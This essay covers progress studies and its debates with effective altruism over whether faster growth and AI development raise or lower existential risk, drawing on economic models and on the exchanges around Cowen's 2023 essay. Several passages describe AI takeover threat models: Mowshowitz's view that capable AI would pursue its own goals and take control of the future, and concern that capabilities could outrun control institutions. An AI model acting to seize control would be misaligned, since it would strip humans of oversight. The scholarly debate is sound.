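# Progress studies and its stance on AI risk

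## What Collison and Cowen proposed and what grew from it

Progress studies is the study of what causes economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advance, with the aim of speeding it up. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the online payments company Stripe, proposed it in The Atlantic in July 2019. A progress movement of writers, institutes and funders, most of them outside universities, grew around their proposal. Members of the movement disagree about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They mostly share older beliefs about growth and about science slowing down, and they bring those beliefs to the argument over AI.

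### The 2019 article

In *We Need a New Science of Progress*, Collison and Cowen (2019) defined progress as "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They considered it understudied because, although many scholars studied parts of it, no broad intellectual movement was trying to understand how progress happens or to speed it up.

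Collison and Cowen opened with the example of William Barton Rogers, who published a manifesto in 1861 for a new kind of research institution that he named the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Over the following decades, he and other reformers, including John D. Rockefeller, borrowed from the German universities and founded or rebuilt many of the best American ones. Collison and Cowen called this "progress engineering". They also observed that much of what later raised living standards everywhere came from small pockets of invention, such as Northern England at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Their other examples were ancient Greece, Renaissance Florence and, today, Silicon Valley for software and the Basel region of Switzerland for the life sciences. They concluded that some environments must be better at producing progress than others, "perhaps by orders of magnitude". They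 wanted to know what the good ones have in common, and why Silicon Valley arose in California rather than in Boston or Japan.

The clusters don't show that anyone can create one on purpose. Nobody planned the one in Northern England in 1780. The university reformers are better evidence that deliberate efforts can work, since they set out to raise their country's capacity for research and largely succeeded. But a few successes picked in hindsight don't show how often such efforts fail.

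Collison and Cowen wanted a field that prescribes as well as explains. Its researchers would study scientists, for example, to work out how they and their funders should act, whereas an anthropologist would only try to understand them. Collison and Cowen called the field "closer to medicine than biology" and proposed to judge it by whether universities, funding agencies, philanthropists and policymakers adopt the measures it identifies. Their agenda included how to spot and train brilliant young people and how to choose which scientists to fund.

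### Why they thought progress was slowing

Cowen had already argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had used up the "low-hanging fruit" of modern history, the gains that came easily, and was now stuck. In *Progress Studies*, an interview with Cowen for The Point magazine, Jon Baskin quotes the book's term for this, a "technological plateau", and presents the new discipline as Cowen's response.

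Collison came to the worry through science. He has described the 2019 article as in some ways a sequel to *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), another Atlantic essay, which he wrote with Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has since written about the dangers of superintelligence. Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields, then used the rankings to see how the quality of the discoveries had changed from decade to decade. They found that, by the scientists' judgement, the most important breakthroughs had kept coming at a nearly constant rate while the time and money going into science had grown enormously, so each dollar and each hour was producing much less. They stopped their physics series at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had yet won the prize, and they took that shortage as a further bad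 sign. But older discoveries have had longer to prove their importance, which could make recent work look weaker than it is.

Within a week of that article, Cowen and Ben Southwood published a longer survey of the evidence, *Is the Rate of Scientific Progress Slowing Down?* (2019), which covered productivity, patents, crop yields, life expectancy and computer chips. They thought the best purely economic measure was total factor productivity (TFP) growth, which is the growth in output that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour, capital and land. If output grows by 10% and those three account for nine percentage points, TFP growth is the remaining 1%. Economists treat it as a rough indicator of new ideas. American TFP grew by well over 2% a year on average between 1919 and 1948 and by about 2% a year until 1973. Growth then averaged about 0.5% a year until 1995, revived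 for a decade or so, and fell back to well below 1% after the financial crisis of 2008.

Cowen and Southwood argued that any value from free online services that the statistics miss is probably too small to explain the productivity slowdown. They cited work by the economist Chad Syverson. The slowdown had left measured American output about 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the whole technology sector made up only 7.7% of the economy in 2004, so uncounted gains there would have to be implausibly large to fill the gap. The slowdown also began in 1973, long before the internet.

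American life expectancy rose by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by about 1.8 years per decade after 1950. Cowen and Southwood call this "pretty strong evidence" of a slowdown in an important area. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the early gains came largely from reducing infant deaths, and a country with low infant mortality can't repeat those gains.

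The most alarming figures in their survey come from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who compared rates of improvement with the number of researchers it took to achieve them. Doubling the density of a computer chip required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, output per researcher had been halving about every 13 years since the 1930s. *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explained that a country therefore has to keep spending more on research to keep improving at the same rate. Cowen and Southwood agreed that output per researcher was falling but thought the figures exaggerated the decline. Many of the people counted as researchers spend their days teaching or doing paperwork. New fields, such as how to run a social network,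 are left out of the comparison because they have no 1960s baseline. Researchers' wages also had not collapsed, which should have happened if each researcher had become so much less useful.

Not everything they measured was declining. World output was growing at three to four per cent a year, probably faster than in any earlier century, as China, India and other poorer countries caught up. The slowdown they describe is in growth per person in rich countries. Joel Mokyr (2018), an economic historian at Northwestern University, was more sceptical of pessimistic accounts like these and wrote of "doomster prophecies". He pointed out that economies had barely grown for some 97% of recorded history, which makes a few disappointing decades a short period on which to base a forecast.

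The case for progress studies rests on the way small differences in annual growth compound. Over a century, income that grows at 2% a year multiplies about 7 times (1.02¹⁰⁰), while income that grows at 3% multiplies about 19 times (1.03¹⁰⁰). Income doubles every 35 years at the slower rate and roughly every 23 at the faster one. Collison and Cowen used the shorter span of a generation. With improvement of 1% a year, children reach adulthood 35% better off than their parents, and with 3% they are about two and a half times as well off. Cowen has built an ethics of growth largely on this arithmetic.

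The economist Robert Gordon calculated that total American output grew 3.2% a year from 1970 to 2006 and 1.4% a year in the decade after. Over a hundred years, the first rate would multiply output by 23 and the second by 4, though neither is certain to hold that long.

### The academic objection

Scott Alexander, in *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, remembers the first reaction to the 2019 article as mostly negative, and the most common complaint was that the field already existed. Diane Coyle, in *The Puzzle of Economic Progress*, a column for Project Syndicate, described "righteous indignation" among academics. She noted that many economists were already studying why technology clusters form where they do and why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did. A writer for the history-of-science magazine Lady Science, in *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds*, accused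 Collison and Cowen of taking credit for inventing interdisciplinary studies, and added that American business and government had spent the whole Cold War obsessed with producing progress. Historians writing for The Conversation, in *Can Progress Studies Contribute to Knowledge?*, traced the pitch back to 1668, when Joseph Glanvill, a fellow of the Royal Society, published an account of the advancement of knowledge since Aristotle to encourage further advances.

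The complaint that economists had been studying progress all along has since grown stronger. Mokyr, who had written about the causes of technological creativity since at least 1990, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026), on the blog Conversable Economist, gives the subtitle of his prize lecture as "Can Progress Be Sustained?"

Cowen replied at once on his blog, Marginal Revolution. In *We need a new science of progress* (2019), he said that the article discusses its antecedents in at least nine paragraphs. Its actual claim was that the existing work is scattered and seldom aimed at action. Suppose a university wants to know how to select and train the most talented students. Psychometricians study which tests predict success, sociologists study how networks find talent, and economists have looked at the backgrounds that produce inventors. These researchers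 publish in different journals and may never meet, and none of them is responsible for telling the university what to do.

Although Coyle reported indignation, she thought that Collison and Cowen were "on to something" on this point. Universities promote people for publishing in ever narrower specialities, so working across departments is risky for young scholars. Adam Thierer, who writes in favour of lightly regulated innovation, made a similar point from the movement's side. In *What Is Progress Studies?* (2019), he wrote that the existing disciplines might already amount to progress studies if their members talked to each other. He also thought it "a bit hubristic" to imagine that anyone would find the exact formula for engineering progress.

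The reply answers the charge that there is nothing new here reasonably well, but it does less to answer a second charge, about values. The writer for Lady Science asked "Progress for whom?", and Coyle also wanted to know who experiences it, given that gross domestic product leaves out much of what people care about. The historians in The Conversation gave the example of the drainage of the English fens in the seventeenth century, a technical success that wrecked local environments and ways of life. Collison and Cowen define progress by the advances that raised living standards, and a researcher who starts from that definition can easily leave out the losses. The movement has since offered a partial answer. The Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* lists "humanism as a standard of value" among the beliefs its attendees share. That identifies whose good is supposed to matter,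 but not how to weigh the people who gain against those who lose.

### The institutions

Alexander thinks the academic objections failed because critics misunderstood what kind of thing progress studies is. He compares it to gender studies, where the scholarship is at the center of a network of activists, scientists and journalists who want to change something. The BBC's *Do we need a better understanding of 'progress'?* (2022) similarly called it a "self-styled academic field and intellectual movement". None of the main progress studies institutions is a university department, which supports his view.

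The first project was Fast Grants, which Cowen, Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started in April 2020 because they worried that the government's usual channels were too slow for a pandemic. It gave donated money to COVID-19 research. The application form took under half an hour, and applicants got a decision within two days and the money within a week. *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (Cowen, Collison and Hsu 2021) reports a survey of recipients in which 64% of respondents said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped up their work by a few months. One funded project was SalivaDirect, a spit test from Yale, whose developers could not get timely money from their own School of Public Health even though the university had an endowment of over $30 billion. Recipients have good reason to speak well of a grant, and the survey had no comparison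 group, so the 64% is best read as an upper estimate, though even a much lower figure would be a serious criticism of ordinary science funding.

In 2021 Hsu and Collison took the idea further by founding the Arc Institute in Palo Alto with the biochemist Silvana Konermann. This non-profit research organisation gives biomedical scientists several years of funding at a time, so they do not have to write a new proposal for each project.

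Jason Crawford began working on progress full-time in 2019, after 18 years as a software engineer, manager and startup founder. His Roots of Progress Institute aims to build what it calls a culture of progress, mainly by training writers. Its fellowship helps people who want to explain progress to a general audience make a living at it under their own names. *Meet the 2026 Blog-Building Intensive Fellows* (2026) announced the fourth cohort, 42 fellows chosen from nearly 400 applicants. They write about topics including housing, ageing research, immigration, energy and AI.

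The institute also runs the Progress Conference in Berkeley, which more than 350 people attended in 2025. For the third conference, in October 2026, the organisers planned for about 400 invited guests and three tracks of talks, on human talent, AI and robotics, and security and resilience. The last track includes AI safety and pandemic preparedness. The political analyst Ruy Teixeira, who went in 2025, met people from the centre-left and the right, libertarians and many startup founders, and found a "fierce and generalized techno-optimism" there. Kevin Kohler, a fellow of the institute, said that Mokyr would make a great speaker at the conference but that its agenda is more about action than disinterested history.

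Works in Progress is the movement's magazine. Writers founded it in 2020, and Stripe now owns it. Its executive editor is Southwood, who wrote the slowdown paper with Cowen. It publishes long articles on subjects such as housing shortages, Japanese railways and weight-loss drugs, and by 2026 it also sold a print edition with six issues a year.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, turns such ideas into proposals for the American government. Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp founded it in 2022, and Wikipedia's *Institute for Progress* says it aims to bring the ideas of effective altruism and progress studies to policymakers. In their launch essay, they set out to accelerate progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". The institute works on building permits, skilled immigration, biotechnology, government funding of science and, increasingly, AI. In August 2026 it published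 23 recommendations on how the United States should prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. In October it published a plan to double the American lead over China in AI by the end of 2027.

### Effective altruism and its vocabulary

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and explicit estimates to find the ways of doing the most good. Clara Collier and Jason Crawford begin *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* with the background that EA and progress studies share, which Collier describes as Californian techies crossed with wonky economists. Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Longtermists have special reason to fear existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because the loss would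 extend over the whole future. In debates about AI, people often express this fear as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. Since p(doom) doesn't specify when the catastrophe would come or whether anyone could prevent it, two people with the same estimate may want quite different policies.

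## Does faster growth make humanity safer?

In June 2021, Crawford posted *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, to find out what people in progress studies and people worried about existential risk (XR) really disagree about. He pictured humanity in a car on "the highway of progress". Both camps like the trip and would rather go faster, as long as the car doesn't crash. People worried about existential risk think the car is out of control, so nobody should accelerate until the steering improves, and it may be wise to brake. People in progress studies think the car is already slowing down and want to speed up. They consider better steering useful but secondary.

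Crawford suspected that the other side would accept any sacrifice for any reduction in risk. He compared this view to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which someone can demand any payment by promising a tiny chance of an enormous reward. He argued that if faster progress could end poverty a century earlier, failing to speed up is itself close to a global catastrophe.

Most of those who replied said this didn't describe them. They didn't want to stop progress in general but worried about particular fields, mainly AI and synthetic biology. They also denied that the probabilities were tiny. An alignment researcher guessed that the AI safety community could cut existential risk by about three percentage points. Another commenter quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calculated in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million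 years, because galaxies last for billions of years. Crawford asked whether a reduction of 0.001% would then justify waiting 10,000 years. One person said yes, at least in the abstract. Another would not accept a 10-million-year delay for such a small reduction.

Crawford wondered whether the disagreement came down to whose lives count. He leaned towards giving priority to people who already exist, all of whom would die during a long delay. One commenter used the car analogy to illustrate the same difference. On a road trip with limited holiday time, a slow driver misses most of the sights. A late arrival matters little to a family moving permanently to a new country, since they would lose everything only if they never got there.

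### Cowen's case for growth

Cowen cares about the distant future as much as the longtermists do, and still puts growth first. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he argues that societies should maximise the sustainable rate of economic growth, as long as they respect a set of nearly absolute human rights. He means growth in what he calls "Wealth Plus", which counts leisure, unpaid work at home and the natural environment as well as gross domestic product.

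Cowen's argument depends on compound growth and one moral premise, that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live. He had defended this premise in 1992 with the philosopher Derek Parfit. Economists often discount future benefits by a few per cent a year. If we discounted lives at 5% a year, one death today would count as much as about 39 billion deaths 500 years from now. Without the discount, a small and lasting increase in the growth rate is worth more than almost any benefit we could hand out today.

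Cowen's standard is sustainable growth, so a country that grew quickly and then destroyed itself would fail it. He asks how to make civilisation more stable and how to deal with environmental problems, as well as how to raise growth. He has said that existential risk was more prominent in early drafts of the book, and that he cut that material back after Richard Posner and others began writing about the subject. He also agrees that the world should spend more on reducing existential risk.

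One reason Cowen doesn't put safety first is that he doubts civilisation will last very long. In a talk at Stanford he guessed, half-jokingly, that we have 700 or 800 years left. Over a period like that, the growth rate matters a great deal. After 500 years, an economy growing at 3% a year would be about 130 times as large as one growing at 2%. If civilisation could last for millions of years, the case for putting safety first would be much stronger.

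### Growth must level off

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained why in *On progress and prosperity* (2014), seven years before Crawford's post. He accepted that growth is the dominant consideration for people living over the next 100 years, and perhaps the next 500, but his objection concerned everyone born later.

Exponential growth can't continue for long on a cosmic timescale. At 2% a year, the economy would multiply by about 10⁸⁶ in 10,000 years. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support vastly more than today's world economy. Progress must eventually slow to a crawl, and people living after that point will be about equally well off whether their ancestors reached it early or late. Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The next hundred years would be much better for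 the people living through them, but after that history would unfold as before, a century ahead of schedule.

Faster progress could still help if a threat such as an asteroid were going to arrive on a fixed date. When a commenter raised this, Christiano put the combined chance of natural disasters and contact with aliens at less than 0.01% a year. He thought that people would create almost all serious dangers, and faster progress brings those dangers closer nearly as fast as it brings the means to handle them. He concluded that the order in which technologies arrive matters much more than the overall pace. This is the case for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

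Christiano assumes that progress will eventually reach its plateau. If a long stagnation made societies poorer, more violent or unable to recover, growth would affect where humanity ends up as well as when it gets there. Crawford calls a failure to sustain progress a global catastrophic risk. In one of the forum's more detailed replies, a commenter agreed that centuries of stagnation would be dangerous but thought they were much less likely than other existential risks.

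### Where an extra dollar does more good

An effective altruist who thinks growth is good may still prefer to fund safety, because so few others do. In the 2021 exchange, a commenter pointed out that the world spent about 2% of its output on research and development and almost nothing on reducing existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested 0.1% of output as a reasonable target for reducing that risk, about 1,000 times what was being spent at the time. Crawford had earlier heard the same point made in dollars, with over $1 trillion a year going to research and development and well under $100 million each to AI safety and to preventing catastrophic pandemics.

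Those figures are now out of date. In 2023 the British government alone committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the leading AI companies employ their own safety teams. The world still spends far more on building AI than on making it safe, but the argument was always about how much good an additional dollar would do. That argument weakens as funders take up the best opportunities, which its supporters acknowledged in 2021.

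Crawford replied that the chance of success also matters. He thought it much more obvious that people could add one or two percentage points to economic growth than that they could stop an AI catastrophe. Growth has a long history, plenty of data and room for trial and error, while the AI catastrophe lies in the future and people may get only one chance to prevent it. He supported AI safety research but thought people might discover too late that they had worked on the wrong problem.

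A commenter objected that nobody can run an experiment on the whole world's output either. Both fields rely on smaller experiments, which are often easier in AI because researchers can train a system and test a safety proposal within hours or weeks. The movement's own account of stagnation also counts against Crawford. Governments in rich countries have wanted faster growth for half a century and had all that history and data to guide them, but productivity growth still slowed.

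### Risk per year and risk per invention

Faster progress helps with some dangers but not others. Suppose humanity faces a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, meaning a 0.2% chance of catastrophe in each year it reaches. Its chance of surviving 100 years is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. If faster progress gets humanity out of danger in 50 years, the chance is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%.

Now suppose that getting out of danger requires building a technology with a one-time 10% chance of killing everyone. Building it sooner doesn't reduce that 10%. Overall survival is about 74% on the slow path and 81% on the fast one, so the fast path is still safer. But haste may mean less safety work. If the one-time risk rises to 20% on the fast path, survival there falls to about 72%, below the slow path. The two paths are equally safe if the fast path's one-time risk is a little under 19%.

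It can even make sense to accept a higher hazard rate for a while. *Book Review*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of temporarily raising the yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.2% to 0.8% to bring it down to 0.05% later. If the higher risk lasted 20 years, it would take about 100 years in total for the later reduction to make up for it. The post adds that this reasoning works less well for risks that come from the transition to a new technology, and many people think AI risk is of this kind.

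### When risk rises and then falls

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, built an economic model of the case for faster growth. Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019) included the abstract. He suggested that we might be living in a "time of perils", with technology advanced enough to destroy us but without enough wealth to make us willing to spend much on safety. Faster growth would get us through this period sooner. His paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, also found that catastrophe is eventually certain if danger rises too steeply with the size of the economy and research runs into diminishing returns too quickly.

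He then rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world that has no safety policy, where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of surviving forever is e⁻ˣ. They rewrite this sum so that it runs over levels of technology instead of years:

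X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, so X falls. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain at the original speed, and speeding up can't make the odds worse. Stopping for good makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. That year may have been safer than today, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

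The result holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which technology keeps getting more dangerous while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of growth. Humanity then has some chance of surviving if growth is slow enough, but faster growth reduces that chance to zero. Many AI safety researchers fear something similar, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the institutions meant to control them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that if transformative AI could come soon, several years of differential technological development could be quite valuable.

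The fuller model explains why the hazard rate might fall at all. A planner decides what fraction, x, of potential output people consume, and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ Aᵅ xᵝ

where δ̄ is a constant, α is how strongly technology raises the danger and β is how strongly cutting consumption reduces it. In a poor society every bit of consumption matters, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the danger grows with technology. In a rich society extra consumption adds little to people's lives and there is more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of output for safety. Risk rises and then falls, like pollution in many accounts of economic development. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve.

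In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if two conditions hold. First, β must be greater than α, so that a society could reduce the danger by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. Second, the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, must be greater than 1. If γ is 1 or less, people want more consumption so strongly that even the planner's best policy ends in catastrophe.

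Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation with γ = 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a current hazard rate of 0.1% a year. In it, the hazard rate starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump came from a technology with a one-time extinction risk above roughly 1.1%, it would leave humanity worse off.

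They also consider danger that comes from developing technologies rather than from having them. Suppose each new invention carries a fixed risk. Inventing twice as fast then doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. One reader in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum discussion of the first version, had expected acceleration to make the risk curve shorter and higher in this way. If working on several inventions at once makes each of them riskier, speed increases the total risk unless better policy offsets it. Policy can offset some of the increase when one safety measure covers many experiments, as testing wastewater for new diseases does, but it helps less when every laboratory needs its own equipment.

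The newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), finds that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that this rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, in which case growth above that rate would increase total risk. The newsletter still concludes that caution should go into directing development rather than slowing it. That doesn't follow if AI development is already faster than the safest rate, and the model doesn't show whether it is.

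The assumption about policy is at least as doubtful. The model's planner values safety more as people get richer, and acts on that, but real governments compete. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of being conquered or outcompeted can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich people become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also say the model is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the safety it predicts comes from wealth leading to stricter regulation sooner.

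### How much risk AI would be worth

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the figures on falling research productivity, asked how much extinction risk people should accept for the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, a number he made up for illustration. In his model, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

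For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio today is about 6. The time it takes to reach the target ratio of 10 depends on the curvature, γ. With γ at 1, the ratio rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold, and society would run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. With γ at 3, the risk is 2%. If the AI's extinction risk is twice as high, at 2% a year, the target ratio drops to 5, below today's 6, and society should not use the AI at all.

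Jones then treats extinction as a one-time risk at adoption. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that he finds worth taking.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption can't raise a person's wellbeing past a fixed ceiling. With γ at 2 or 3, that ceiling is low enough that infinite consumption is worth little more than fast growth. But halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy to 200 years, a gain people can weigh directly against the chance of dying in a catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can therefore accept far more risk than someone who expects it only to make people richer, even if the two agree about everything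 else.

Caring more about the future widens the gap between the risk worth accepting for higher consumption alone and the risk worth accepting for longer lives as well. If AI brings only consumption, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, as a longtermist would expect. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds acceptable risks above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. That figure depends on a discount rate chosen so that the future with AI is almost infinitely valuable. In a simpler version without discounting, where doubling lifespans doubles the population, the highest acceptable risk is 50%.

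Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is much worse and would accept less risk than his table allows. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer, which is central to the argument over a slowdown. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an EA Forum post that extends his model, looked at how long such a pause should last. Its author found an error in the code in August 2025, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

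In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner model a society that can pay to reduce AI risk. They compare scenarios ranging from abundance to extinction after an AI takeover, without assuming that every takeover leads to extinction. They find that even when extinction is unlikely, a person weighing the outcomes would spend far more on AI safety than the world does now, and in some cases would prefer that nobody build an AI that could take over. The case for spending depends on how much risk the money can remove, which nobody has measured.

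## Cowen's case for going ahead with AI, and the replies

Jones could work out how much risk was worth taking only after assuming a probability of extinction, a number Cowen thinks nobody knows. In December 2022 Cowen gave a talk on effective altruism at the University of St Andrews, and *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) quotes his description of the movement's fear that AI "may pulp us into paperclips". He was interested in the historical and sociological question of how this worry had become intertwined with fighting malaria. Three months later, with ChatGPT already in wide use, he published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on Marginal Revolution. It drew long replies from writers who share much of his enthusiasm for growth.

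### The argument of the 2023 essay

Cowen (2023) moves quickly between history, psychology and foreign policy, but his reasoning comes down to six claims.

1. Most living Americans have known only an unusually stable period, in which the United States dominated much of the world and no truly radical technological change took place. AI is ending that stability, and American dominance may end soon as well.
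2. Nobody can foresee the long-term or even the medium-term effects of a radical new technology. Nobody foresaw those of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels.
3. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore unlikely, and human extinction is one of those scenarios.
4. Staying put is not an option. The old stability will end whatever Americans do about AI, and if they wait, China may take the lead. No international agreement to hold everyone back is realistic.
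5. AI offers immense benefits, including help with other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership.
6. So "we should take the plunge", while people keep working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what their operators intend.

Cowen means the part about alignment. He had paid for some of that research himself through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

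Cowen acknowledges that the printing press helped bring on Europe's wars of religion and later spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. However, history is a biased sample, because people can only look back on technologies that humanity survived. The record would contain no extinctions whether the danger had been tiny or considerable.

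Cowen also argues that clever people talk themselves into pessimism because destroying things is easier than creating them. Anyone who imagines the future from scratch will therefore find ruin easier to describe than a world that keeps working, and will grow gloomier the longer they argue. This may well be true of some people, but it doesn't show how far off their estimates are.

Cowen calls his attitude "radical agnosticism". The situation he describes is close to Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can responsibly assign a probability. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this from ordinary risk in 1921. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, because she knows the odds. She faces uncertainty if she has to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn without knowing how many of the balls are red.

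Knightian uncertainty doesn't usually make people bolder. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. In one common model, people judge each option by the worst odds they consider plausible. Someone who thought the chance of extinction from AI could be anything from 1% to 30% would then act as if it were 30%. Cowen could fairly answer that holding back has unknown dangers too, such as war or a world led by China. But his conclusion would then depend on his claims about China, international agreements and the benefits of AI, which are also forecasts, and which he makes with some confidence.

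### Unknown odds and low odds

The most disputed step in Cowen's argument is the one from "nobody can foresee the effects" to "extinction is unlikely". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander called this step the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain.

Alexander considered several ways to justify this step in Cowen's argument. One was that Cowen might have been relying on a base rate, since people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everyone. Alexander replied that a more intelligent species had replaced its predecessor in the human line about a dozen times, and that this base rate would put the danger near 100%. He meant that choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument, which Cowen hadn't given. He didn't claim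 that the second estimate was better.

Cowen may instead have been counting scenarios, so that each of a hundred possible futures gets about a 1% chance. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, or they might want to buy uranium and leave. Counting scenarios is a bad way to estimate the danger, because anyone could push the estimated chance of slaughter below 1% by thinking up more harmless stories.

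Alexander's own rule has a similar problem. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" can't all be 50% likely, because no two of them can be true together. Alexander reached his own estimate, a 33% chance that AI causes extinction, by thinking about the question for a long time, not by applying this rule. He wanted Cowen to think it through too and name a number.

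Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility", and it matters what probability he has in mind. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, people should accept a risk of up to about 5% in return for 10% growth, so a 1% risk would be acceptable but a 10% risk would not.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered the essay almost line by line. He agreed with Cowen about nearly every technology in history, and thought most of the technologies people had managed to suppress would have been good too. He also expected great things from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. But he thought sufficiently capable AI would be more than a tool, because it would pursue goals, work faster than people and make copies of itself. He expected anything with those advantages to take control of the future.

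Mowshowitz thinks most futures in which people lose control go badly for them, and that good outcomes need particular things to go right. If he is right, extinction is not one narrow scenario among hundreds. He also doubts that radical change is as unpredictable as Cowen claims. Nobody watching the first fires could have predicted the steam engine, but someone might have guessed that humans would come to dominate the Earth at the expense of other animals.

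Cowen makes fun of "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". His suspicion is sensible when an argument needs every one of its parts. If nine steps each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all nine are right is only 13% (0.8⁹). But if there are ten independent ways for things to go wrong, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Cowen sees the case for AI risk as a long chain of steps, while Mowshowitz sees many ways to reach the same outcome. They disagree about how AI works, and the history of printing can't settle that.

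Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose growth model came up earlier, debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference and then published his side in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023). He pointed out that Cowen had been just as agnostic about AI progress. When the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky argued that human-level AI could come soon, Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt. A year later, Cowen called AI a transformational advance. Several people who had predicted that advance were worried about controlling AI, including the researchers who built GPT-3 and then left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

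This is good evidence against the claim that no one can foresee anything about AI, but weaker evidence about extinction. Predicting that larger models will perform better means extending a measured trend, and no such trend exists for the loss of human control.

### Standing still, slowing down and China

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that the flight is leaving anyway because the stable period is over, so people should at least get something for their trouble. Mowshowitz answers that if everyone has to fly eventually, it makes sense to work on aircraft safety first. Cowen shows that change will continue, but not that every speed of AI development is equally dangerous.

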